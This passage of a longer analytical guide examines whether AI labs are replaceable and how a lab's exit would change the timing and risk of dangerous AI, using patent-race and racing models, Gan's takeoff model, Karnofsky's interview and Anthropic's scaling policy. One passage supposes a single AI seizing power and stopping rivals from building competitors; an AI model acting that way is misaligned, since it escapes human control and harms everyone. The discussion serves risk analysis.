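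Loury finds that when more firms compete, each spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner. This holds if the other firms cut back only a little when one firm spends a little more. So if one firm leaves, the remaining firms spend more but do not fully make up for the loss, and the replacement rate is above 0 and below 1.

Suppose, for example, that a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate, that firms discount the future at 5% a year, and that the prize is just large enough for three firms to each choose a hazard rate of 0.2 per year. With only two firms, Loury's conditions imply that each would choose about 0.216. The expected wait would be 2.3 years, and the two firms would replace about 15% of the missing firm's rate. This percentage depends on the assumptions.

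Two features of the model limit its use here. First, firms can buy as much research as they want, so they gain nothing when a departing rival frees up staff and chips. Second, the discovery itself does no harm, however early it comes, although Loury finds that too many firms enter and that they waste money duplicating each other's work.

### When rates are not constant or independent

With a constant hazard rate, a lab that has spent five years training large models is no more likely to succeed next week than it was in its first week. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that models like Loury's are not really races, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

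In the model, a firm's chance of succeeding at any moment, if it hasn't already, rises with the time it has spent on research. In the simplest case, two firms compete for a prize that would repay the research of one firm but not of both, and one firm starts earlier. If the later firm can never overtake the earlier one in experience, it drops out immediately, even if it is only a day behind.

If the leader had never existed, the other firm would have done the same research alone, delaying the discovery only by the length of the leader's head start. But if the leader closes after the other firm has dropped out, nobody is left to continue the research. A lab could therefore be almost fully replaceable at its founding and irreplaceable now. One would expect the opposite from looking only at how easily rivals could hire its staff.

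The late starter has reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. It might do so by finishing an early stage of the research first, or by making progress for a while before the leader notices. Meta and xAI were several months behind the leaders in September 2026 and had not dropped out, so either they hoped to overtake or they thought the market had room for several developers.

Rising rates also shorten the delay that an exit causes. If every lab's rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, and three labs still take 1.67 years on average, losing one of them delays the system by four and a half months instead of ten. Labs keep adding chips and increasingly use their own models to do research, so their rates are probably rising. If progress followed a fixed schedule instead of depending on luck, the leader's exit would delay the system by its lead over the next lab,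 and any other lab's exit would cause no delay. Anthropic led OpenAI by less than a month on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

The assumption that labs progress independently is also doubtful, because they learn from each other and buy from the same suppliers. Suppose that shared breakthroughs, which let any lab build the system, arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year, and that each lab adds 0.1 through work that only it can use. Three labs still have a combined rate of 0.6 and a wait of 1.67 years. Without one of them, the rate is 0.5 and the wait is 2 years, a delay of four months. This assumes that shared breakthroughs would arrive just as often without that lab. If it had been producing many of them, the delay would be longer.

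### Two ways to count catastrophe

The calculation so far covers who builds the system and when, but not how much harm it does. Let *q* be the chance that a lab's dangerous system, once built, causes a catastrophe. Suppose all three labs are equally likely to be first, and *q* is 20% for two of them and 10% for the third, which is more careful.

If only the first system matters, the risk is the average of the labs' values of *q*, weighted by their chances of being first:

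risk = (20% + 20% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 16.7%

If every lab eventually builds a dangerous system and each is a separate danger, the world escapes only if all three avoid a catastrophe:

risk = 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 42.4%

The two methods disagree about whether the careful lab's exit would be good news.

| | All three labs | Without the careful lab | Without one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first system matters | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
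| Every system is a separate danger | 42.4% | 36% | 28% |

When only the first system matters, a lab reduces the risk by being more careful than its rivals are on average, because it sometimes wins a race that one of them would have won. This is the numerical version of the founding argument for a safety-focused lab. When every system is a separate danger, the careful lab doesn't stop anyone else from building one, so it adds 6.4 percentage points of risk. It would still add some risk if it were a hundred times as careful as its rivals.

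In that case, a defender has to argue that the lab makes its rivals safer. If its research and example reduced each rival's *q* from 20% to less than about 15.7%, the total risk with all three labs would be below the 36% that the rivals would pose alone. Amodei's race to the top is a claim of this kind.

A critic can use the date in a similar way when only the first system matters. The careful lab's exit raises the risk from 16.7% to 20%, but it also gives everyone ten more months on average. If safety research in those months reduced the rivals' *q* from 20% to below 16.7%, the exit would lower the risk.

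The period the speaker has in mind also matters. Three labs have a 45% chance of building the first dangerous system within a year, and two have a 33% chance. With the same values of *q*, the chance that the first dangerous system is built within a year and causes a catastrophe is 7.5% with the careful lab and 6.6% without it. The two chances become equal over a period of just under three years, and over longer periods the careful lab's exit raises the risk. Someone who expects the world to be much better prepared in two years should therefore view the exit more favourably than someone who expects no improvement.

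Steven Adler's remark that many researchers think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed does not settle the matter either. Suppose the careful lab is far ahead, with a rate of 0.5 a year against 0.1 for each of its rivals. If only the first system matters, the careful lab accounts for 56% of the total risk despite its lower *q*. Yet its exit would raise the risk from 12.9% to 20%, because the first system would then certainly come from a less careful lab. Its exit would also lengthen the wait from 1.4 years to 5. A critic could reply that three and a half more years of preparation matter more than the difference in care.

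### What decides between the two counts

The choice depends on what happens after somebody builds a dangerous system and no catastrophe follows. Later systems stop mattering if the first one's owner uses it to prevent others from building unsafe ones, if it helps every lab make its own system safe, or if it alarms governments enough that they halt the rest. If none of these happens, rivals keep building and each new system brings its own danger.

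It matters how soon the second system follows the first. In the three-lab example with constant rates, the gap averages 2.5 years, which might be long enough to pass laws or share a safety method. If the second lab is only a few weeks behind, the first would have to act extremely fast. The leading developers are close together in 2026, which is some evidence for counting every system, though a sudden acceleration could widen the gap just when it matters.

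The kind of catastrophe also matters. Terrorists need only one model that will help them, so each lab that sells or loses control of a capable model gives them another chance. By contrast, a single AI ends the race if it seizes power and prevents anyone from building a competitor.

In the example with equal rates, removing the careful lab lowers the risk unless there is more than about a 66% chance that only the first system matters. A defender who relies on the first-system count therefore needs to be fairly confident in it, though not certain.

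The 42.4% figure also assumes that the labs' failures are independent. Labs train their models in similar ways and read the same research, so a flaw in one lab's system may be in all of them. In the extreme case, the two less careful labs always fail together, and the careful lab's system fails only when theirs would. The risk is then 20% with or without the careful lab. Shared flaws therefore weaken the case for the careful lab to leave, and if it stayed and published a solution to one, it could protect everyone.

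### When competition changes how careful labs are

Both counts treat each lab's *q* as fixed, but a lab may take fewer precautions when it has more rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, so this is a version of the first-system count.

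The teams also share a level of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as how hard the AI is to develop compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. When μ is low, skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

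1 − μ ÷ (*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 67% for three teams and 50% for two. If every team knows every capability, the figures are 75% and 67%. The chance of being first is refilled in both cases, and the remaining teams also become more careful.

When capabilities are public, it matters which team leaves. The strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second-strongest divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and an enmity of 1. The winner's lead is 0.2, so the risk is 80%. The consequences of an exit are:

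- if the weakest team leaves, the risk is still 80%;
- if the strongest leaves, the new leader is 0.5 ahead and the risk is 50%;
- if the second-strongest leaves, the leader is 0.7 ahead and the risk is 30%.

Removing the leader's closest rival helps more than removing the leader.

Removing a team can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and only weak ones cut corners. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, removing one of three teams lowers the risk from 63% to 56%. But with μ at 4, it raises the risk from 3.1% to 4.7%, because a weak team is more likely to win when it has fewer competitors.

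The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model differ only in capability, so the model doesn't include a lab whose convictions lead it to accept a lower chance of winning for the sake of safety. The model also doesn't represent when events happen, so it can't show whether a lab's exit would delay the disaster.

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), every developer that ignores safety carries the risk, whether or not it wins. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. If they move one and a half times as fast and the final prize is large and close, everyone is better off playing safe once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%. But developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most play safe only once that chance exceeds 78%. Between those figures, competition leads developers to ignore safety even though they would all be better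 off playing safe.

The researchers get similar results when a setback also harms other developers and when more than two compete. But in their model, a setback loses developers money that they could earn again elsewhere. When the chance of a setback is below 33%, everyone does best by ignoring safety, which would be absurd if the setback were human extinction.

### How the number of labs affects their speed

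Gan's November 2026 model combines a shared risk of catastrophe with competition for a commercial prize. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard rate in the model is the rate of catastrophe, not the rate at which labs build the system.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business, so each lab's hazard adds to the total. Adding the hazards is equivalent to multiplying together the labs' chances of avoiding a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh instead make the risk depend only on the leader's technology.

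Each lab chooses what share of its computing to spend on capability research. A larger share makes it arrive sooner and improves its chance of winning the prize, but usually increases the danger. Gan calculates a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay has to reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. For *N* labs,

racing hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The formula multiplies *r* by *N* because each lab counts only its own part of the hazard, one *N*th of the total. The rest of the formula represents the prospect of taking the prize from *N* − 1 rivals.

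With three labs, *r* contributes about 0.75% a month and the contest about 7.5%, so the hurdle is 8.3%. To clear it, a month's delay would have to cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
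| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These inputs are illustrative, not estimated from how labs behave. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. If he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the hurdle for three labs is 1.7%. If the chance is below about 12%, the labs would not choose the assumed level of research at any value of κ. In surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were between 5% and 10%, though these were not specifically for such a takeoff.

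The value of delay in the model also depends on Gan's assumption that a year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. At that rate, the ten months gained in the three-lab example would cut the danger by more than half, far more than the sixth that a critic needs. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and labs would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule.

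The table also holds the industry's total hazard fixed for a given level of research. With two labs instead of three, each carries half of the total instead of a third, so a lab's exit removes none of the danger directly. The entire fall from 75% to 53% comes from the other two labs slowing down. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect of competition and does not claim that a real lab would add no danger of its own.

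Gan also considers a fixed hazard per lab. Each lab then counts the same fraction of its own hazard however many rivals it has, and his formula gives hurdles of about 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0% for two, three and four labs. A fourth lab no longer makes the others race harder, and if one of three labs leaves, the other two slow down only a little. But its departure also removes its hazard, so the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 60% even if the other two did not slow down at all. Total risk rises with the number of labs in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

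In both versions, rivals don't get a departing lab's chips, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model divide a fixed pool. If rivals took over the chips, they would move faster than Gan's figures imply.

Instead of leaving, a careful lab might hope to reduce the danger by improving safety at every lab. Gan tests a related change by raising the share of computing that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because the labs offset part of the extra safety by racing faster, with 75% of their computing in research. In his main version, the risk would fall by almost exactly as much if one of the three labs did not exist. The match is a coincidence of the inputs, but it suggests a lab would have to greatly improve its rivals' practices to make up for the competition it adds.

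A lab can also stay in business and slow down alone. In Gan's example, one of three labs cuts the share of its computing used for research from 50% to 0.06%, the level that a common rule would set. The other two also slow down, from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up to take its place. This lengthens their takeoff period from 18 months to about 20. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab's own lower hazard, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had stayed at 50%.

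When one of *N* labs makes a small cut, the others slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that a lab keeps if it loses, and speed up if it is less. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small cut has no effect on the others. With four labs the threshold is 8, and it rises further with more labs.

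## Finding where an argument changes what is being replaced

Claims about customers, rank, chips and danger each need different evidence, but an argument about a lab rarely stays with one of these subjects. It may start with customers and end with human extinction, and its reasoning can fail even if all its evidence is sound. The usual fault is equivocation, which means using a word in two senses when the conclusion follows only if the word keeps one meaning. "Place", "replace" and "anyway" are especially prone to it.

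A reader can look for the fault in four steps:

1. Write the argument out as numbered premises, with the conclusion last.
2. Beside each "place", "replace" or "anyway", write the quantity it refers to. Do the same for related words such as "lead", "first" and "pace".
3. Mark every point where the quantity changes.
4. At each mark, look for a linking premise, which is a stated claim that connects the two quantities. If there isn't one, write the most modest claim that would do the job and ask what evidence supports it.

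### A short argument and its repair

Here is an invented defence of a lab:

> If our lab closed, our customers would go to our rivals. The rivals would take our place, and someone would build the same AI anyway. So our lab adds no risk.

| Premise | Quantity |
|---|---|
| 1. Customers would go to rivals. | Revenue, in dollars |
| 2. Rivals would take the lab's place. | Revenue, if this follows from premise 1 |
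| 3. Someone would build the same AI anyway. | The capability of the best models, and when they arrive |
| 4. The lab adds no risk. | The total risk of catastrophe |

The quantity being replaced changes between premises 2 and 3, and again between premises 3 and 4. The first change is easy to miss because readers can take "place" to mean either the revenue in premise 1 or the leading position in premise 3.

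The argument needs two linking premises. One is that rivals would turn the extra revenue into as much AI development as the lab did. The other is that their development would be as dangerous as the lab's.

Suppose rivals would take over 90% of the lab's revenue if it closed, but are short of chips, so that each dollar buys them half as much development as it bought the lab. They would replace 45% of its development. If their work were 20% more dangerous than the lab's, they would replace 54% of the danger (0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2), so the lab's net addition to the total risk would be 46% of the risk it poses. If their work were two and a half times as dangerous, they would replace 113% of the danger, and closing the lab would raise the total risk, which is the founding argument's conclusion.

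Good evidence for the first linking premise would be a rival that trained more after its revenue grew for reasons other than better models, though the rival might need a year or more to build working data centres with the money. The second premise is harder to support because no lab has yet caused a catastrophe. An investigator can compare the labs' safeguards and their records of smaller accidents, but a good record on small accidents may be weak evidence about the risk of large ones.

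A critic can make the same mistake:

> No third company can match the two leaders, so nobody would take this lab's place. The lab therefore adds all the risk it poses.

This argument draws a conclusion about total risk from the number of leading developers. The conclusion follows only if developers further back would never build anything as dangerous. But a company that is a year behind might build the same system a year later, in which case the lab makes the system arrive a year earlier and perhaps changes nothing else.

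An argument can change quantities as long as there is a reason for the change. Few people care about a lab's revenue for its own sake, so any argument that starts with revenue has to move on to something else. Often the person making the argument has a reason but has not thought to state it, so it is fair to ask for it before accusing anyone of equivocation.

### Karnofsky on leaving the race

80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, contains one of the fullest cases for staying in the race. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was by then advising Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He is married to the company's president and warned listeners that he was not neutral.

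The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether other companies would slow down at all if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky replied that progress would slow, mostly because some people who now work on capabilities would stop. He then imagined a larger change, in which everyone in the world who is as worried about AI as he is stays away from AI companies. His argument about that world runs as follows, with the quantities added in brackets:

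1. The remaining developers would take all the investment (capital, at a replacement rate of 1).
2. They would take much of the talent, but people who work on capabilities for the sake of safety would be gone (researchers, at a rate below 1).
3. Progress would therefore slow slightly (speed).
4. Other things being equal, slower progress is good (the value of delay).
5. On balance, the result would be bad (the overall outcome).

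Karnofsky distinguishes the senses of "slot" more carefully than most. He gives capital and staff different replacement rates and accepts that the total number of researchers would fall. He also separates the length of a delay from its value. When Wiblin suggested that such a withdrawal would have mattered more in the past, Karnofsky agreed that it would have caused a larger slowdown ten years earlier, but said that each month of delay would have been worth less because hardly anyone would have used it well.

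However, step 5 does not follow from the other four. Steps 3 and 4 imply that the withdrawal would do a little good. The verdict also depends on the premise that the world would lose something worth more than the delay. Karnofsky defends this premise elsewhere in the interview. He says a competitive frontier company can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, make responsible practices an advantage in recruiting, and publish evidence about what advanced models can do.

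Changing one premise at a time shows what each contributes. If rivals replaced everyone and progress didn't slow at all, Karnofsky's verdict would be stronger, because the world would lose the safety work and gain no time. If they replaced few people, the benefit of the delay might outweigh the loss. Suppose that losing the safety work adds three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that each month of delay removes one. The risk then rises by one point if the delay is two months and falls by one point if it is four. The verdict therefore depends on how long a delay "slightly" means, and Karnofsky doesn't say how many months he has in mind.

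The verdict also applies to the larger change and may not apply to Anthropic's exit alone. If progress would slow only slightly when all worried people left, it would probably slow even less when only those at one company did. But less safety work would be lost too, since worried people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be doing it. The argument doesn't show whether the slowdown or the loss of safety work shrinks more.

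Karnofsky was arguing against the view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would like to slow down but none will do so alone. He thinks many of them simply want to race. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, they would be delighted and think "now we have a better chance of winning". They would be right, but a company's chance of winning is relative to the competition, so we couldn't infer from their delight how fast they would then go. Even the purely profit-seeking companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes slow down.

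Karnofsky said he would be very surprised if Elon Musk secretly wished to slow down. Fourteen months later, Musk was among those who endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. The endorsement is weak evidence against Karnofsky's account of what rivals want, because Musk gave up nothing by making it.

The summary on the podcast's page is less precise than the interview. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky believes that little would change if safety-minded people withdrew, because the remaining actors "would eagerly fill the gap". Those actors would replace the capital and some of the staff, but by Karnofsky's own account they would not replace the safety work, which is why he thinks the withdrawal would be bad.

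### Anthropic's policy on competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) hardly relies on the word "place" in its arguments about competitors, but other phrases in it raise the same problem.

| Phrase | Quantity | Premise that the argument also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The least protected developers would "set the pace" | Which developer leads, or how fast the best models improve | Weak protections make a developer fast enough to lead |
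| Responsible developers would "lose their ability to do safety research" | Access to models near the frontier | The pause lasts long enough for the lab's existing models to become a poor guide to new ones |
| Risks "unavoidably posed" by others | Rivals' absolute risk | Rivals would pose the same risk without Anthropic |
| A "significant lead" | Months between Anthropic and the next developer | Delay is no longer worthwhile once a rival is close |

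The first two phrases come from the argument against pausing alone, which concludes that the world could be less safe as a result. But the developer with the weakest protections might be far behind. On Epoch AI's September scores, OpenAI would have led if Anthropic had stopped, however weak the protections were at developers further back. Safeguards take time and chips, so a careless developer has some advantage. The policy does not address the factual question of whether that advantage is large enough to put such a developer in front.

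A commenter on LessWrong objects that "cautious" describes what a developer does, not a permanent trait. If a cautious developer keeps up with an incautious one by also going as fast as it can, the commenter sees no reason to keep calling it cautious. The objection is fair, because "cautious" is another word that can change its meaning partway through an argument. Someone defending the label can reply that two labs moving at the same speed may still test and guard their models very differently, but has to show that they do.

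Anthropic provided a small test of the argument in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models as well.

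Anthropic kept its ability to do safety research during the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Rivals got none of these people, though they might have if the lab had closed. On Epoch AI's index, six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points, which is too little for outsiders to detect reliably. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so the only evidence of a delay comes from the company. If the delay was real, it shows that a lab can pause briefly without losing what, according to the policy, it would lose by pausing alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if the pause lasted a year.

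The policy also doesn't forbid such a pause. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" stopping even in cases its commitments don't cover. It argues against promising to stop regardless of what others do, which is easier to defend than the claim that stopping unilaterally never helps.

Some of Anthropic's statements go further than the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that the company had said "you can't do safety from second place". Read literally, this is about rank. Anthropic's founding essay argued only that safety researchers need models near the frontier, and a lab three weeks behind the leader has those. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. "Second place" may have been shorthand for "far behind", but taken as stated, the remark implies that a careful lab must always try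 to be first.

The policy's definition of marginal risk analysis has a different ambiguity. It describes an argument that Anthropic's risks are "relatively lower" once one keeps in mind the risks that others unavoidably pose. "Relatively lower" could mean lower than a rival's risk, or it could mean a small addition to the total. Suppose a rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a 10% chance, independently of each other:

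- Anthropic's risk is half its rival's;
- the total risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%, so Anthropic adds 8 percentage points;
- if the rival's risk would have been only 15% without competition from Anthropic, Anthropic adds 13 points.

A lab can therefore be safer than its rival and still add more risk than its own system poses. The policy's required comparison with competitors would not reveal this, because Anthropic does not have to include what they would do if it held back. The company could meet every requirement without estimating a replacement rate, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for one before giving their approval.

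In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assessed the February 2026 version of the policy for GovAI, a research organisation. They think the collective action problem is real. In their view, if Anthropic had kept its old promise to pause and the escape clause that went with it, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small "even when it wasn't". They prefer the present policy for its honesty. The incentive has probably weakened, since Anthropic no longer needs to claim that its marginal risk is small to get out of a promise. But it remains, because a company that wants to release a model still benefits from a low estimate of that risk and still makes the first estimate.

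The quantity also changed between versions of the escape clause. As Williams and Freund describe it, the first version applied if a reckless developer was likely to cause an "imminent global catastrophe". The second applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's concern had changed from a rival causing a disaster first to a rival building a capable model first. Anyone who treats these as equivalent needs a premise about how often such a model leads to disaster.

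Williams and Freund also make two criticisms that don't depend on who would replace whom. A pause could have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted others to act. And if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is less concerned with the wording because he regards the document as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" that Anthropic can change at any time.

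### When a lead is significant

The promise to delay while Anthropic has a "significant lead" became much less hypothetical in November 2026. One way to reach the promise's threshold is to double the rate of AI progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If the best models normally gained the equivalent of nine times as much computing in a year, they would have to gain the equivalent of 81 times as much.

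*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the US regulator it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. A day earlier, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

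If the models that Anthropic expects count as imminent, the promise now depends on whether a competitor will "soon" have one too. The announcement that StanislavKrym quotes describes American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic will rarely have to keep the promise if "soon" includes a few months, but might have to keep it now if "soon" means a few weeks.

The policy labels this case "Anthropic in the lead", but the condition is about a gap in time rather than a rank. In September Anthropic was first on Epoch AI's scores by less than a month, so its lead was small. A lead can also refer to released models or to everything a company has built. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic lost time in the market but still had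 the model, so its lead in what it could build may not have shrunk by the same amount.

Tying delay to a lead makes sense because a developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety and still be first. Lifland applies this reasoning to countries. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States probably needs an international agreement.

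The promise lasts only as long as the lab's lead, which assumes that the lab's caution is pointless once a rival has caught up. That assumption is reasonable if only the first dangerous system matters. But if every such system is a separate danger, a lab still reduces the total risk by keeping its own system off the market.

A second promise applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the danger. Anthropic would then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay in that situation, which is the one the argument against pausing alone is about.

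### A score for harm per dollar

A LessWrong user asked others to score the leading labs by their influence on the future per dollar spent. One commenter gave the average company −100 and Anthropic −75. The commenter also believed that Anthropic makes things worse on net by adding to competition, and that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one under anyone else's.

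The last two claims can both be true, although one is against Anthropic and the other in its favour, because they concern different quantities. The first is about total risk with and without the company. The second is about how dangerous the system would be if Anthropic were the one to build it. Suppose two labs are equally likely to build a superintelligence first, and each one's system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Anthropic joins as a third lab with an equal chance of being first. The added competition leads the other two to cut corners, which raises the chance that their systems would kill everyone to 25% each, while the chance for Anthropic's system is 22%. The total risk rises from 20% to 24%, although Anthropic's system is the least dangerous of the three.

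The score of −75 can fit with both claims, depending on what it measures. If it describes the direct harm that a dollar does at Anthropic, the reader still has to ask where the dollar would otherwise have gone. Let *r* be the fraction of Anthropic's spending that average companies would have done in its absence. Then

net effect per dollar = −75 + 100*r*.

At a replacement rate of 50%, Anthropic does net harm of 25 per dollar. At 75% its net effect is zero, and at 90% it does net good of 15. On this reading, someone who gives these scores and also thinks Anthropic makes things worse must believe the rate is below 75%, unless other effects of competition outweigh the gain. But "influence on the future" could already mean the difference the dollar makes. The score would then include replacement and its effects on competitors, so applying the formula would count them twice.

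A score per dollar doesn't show which lab does the most harm. A lab scoring −75 that spends twice as much as one scoring −100 does 50% more total harm. The user who asked the question also saw that adding a competitor may do harm that hardly depends on how much it spends. The user suggested imagining all the labs at the same size. That makes the scores easier to compare, but it leaves out the harm of having another lab, which is this commenter's objection to Anthropic.

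The commenter added that there was a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic was the worst company, because its partial attention to safety might reassure people and prevent good regulation. This is consistent with the middling score of −75 if that score is a median. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the true figure is −75 and a 40% chance that it is −200. The median is still −75, but the average is −125, which is worse than the score for an ordinary company. None of these numbers comes from measurement, and another person in the discussion said their uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude.

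### Uneven counting

An argument can use every word consistently and still judge a lab's harms and benefits by different standards. A defender might say rivals would have built the same models anyway and then credit the lab with all its safety research, as if nobody else would have done any. A critic might blame the lab for all the competition it brings while dismissing its safety research as work others would have done.

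Suppose that a lab's activities do 10 units of harm and 6 units of good, before allowing for what others would have done.

| Who is counting | Harm that others would do anyway | Good that others would do anyway | Net effect of the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 90% | 0% | +5 |
| Critic | 10% | 90% | −8.4 |
| Same rate for both | 50% | 50% | −2 |
| Same high rate for both | 90% | 90% | −0.4 |
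| Slightly different rates | 90% | 80% | +0.2 |

If the harm and the good are replaced at the same rate, replacement makes the net effect smaller but can't turn harm into good. "Someone else would do it anyway" can therefore make a harmful lab's net effect positive only if it applies more to the harm than to the good. When both rates are high, a small difference is enough, such as the ten percentage points in the last row.

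A defender can reply that the rates do differ. Customers pay for capable models, so any rival has a reason to build them. Safety research often benefits developers that didn't pay for it, so companies have less reason to do it. Karnofsky's view of rivals leads to the same result, because people who don't believe in the risks will take a departing lab's capital but won't continue its safety work.

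That is a good reason to expect a difference, but Karnofsky's premise about benefits also applies to companies other than Anthropic. He says that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. Anthropic is one of a small group of such companies, and at least one other may be willing to provide the same benefits. His claim is more convincing for a world in which everyone worried about risk has left all of these companies.

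Critics can make the same reply. Few people in 2021 could have built a lab able to compete with OpenAI, so that competition may have been hard to replace. But much safety research needs only a capable model to study, and researchers outside the labs can now use open-weight models a few months behind the best. They still can't do some work, such as monitoring how millions of customers use a model. The rates for two kinds of safety work at the same lab may therefore differ widely.

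The best evidence would come from applying the same test to a lab's safety work and its capability work. An investigator could list the lab's main safety methods and capability advances, then find out how long each took to appear independently elsewhere. If rivals were usually about to make the same capability advances but had not begun comparable safety work, the defender's uneven rates would be justified. If outside researchers were close behind on safety, the critic's uneven rates would be justified instead. The investigator should choose the lists before looking at the dates and use the same imagined change and deadline for both.

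Influence on other companies needs the same treatment. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after it published the first one in 2023. This may be the race to the top, but the order of publication doesn't prove it, because public or government pressure might have produced the frameworks anyway. Drafts that predate Anthropic's framework would be evidence for the second explanation. Williams and Freund also fear that companies will use Anthropic's weaker pause language as an excuse to weaken their own. A defender who credits Anthropic with the 11 frameworks should also be ready to blame it for any weakening that follows its example.

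Amodei says that Anthropic has several times sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the overall strategy. Sacrifices like these are good evidence that a company means what it says, but they don't show how much safer the world became, since a rival may have picked up the revenue and built the same thing a month later.

Anthropic's staff transfers in 2026 offer a chance to compare the two rates directly. If the transfers went as Mathur describes, capability work lost people and safety work gained them at about the same time. Over the following year, an investigator could check whether rivals hired more capability researchers than they had planned, and whether they cut safety projects because Anthropic was now doing similar work. Both effects may be too small to find, since 100 people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff.

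## A worked assessment of a lab's exit

This section works through an example, from the first statement of the claim to the written conclusion, to show how an assessment can keep the four meanings of "slot" separate and still reach a verdict about risk. The labs and their numbers are invented, and the example uses real evidence only to test some of the assumptions.

In this example, four labs (S, A, B and F) build frontier models, and S is the careful one. S, A and B are within three months of the best model, and F is six months behind it. S closes in January 2027. Its training runs and service to customers end, and its staff and chips become available. The assessment compares this with a world in which S stays open, and gives rivals until January 2028 to replace what S supplied. These details fill in the five blanks of the testable claim, once for each quantity.

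The comparison makes sense only if S could have stayed open, and S could have carried on for years. When a company in a merger case says it is failing, Britain's competition authority, the CMA, considers whether the company would have left the market anyway. If S had been about to run out of money, an assessor would have to compare closure in January with bankruptcy a few months later, and the difference might be tiny.

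### What the rivals take over

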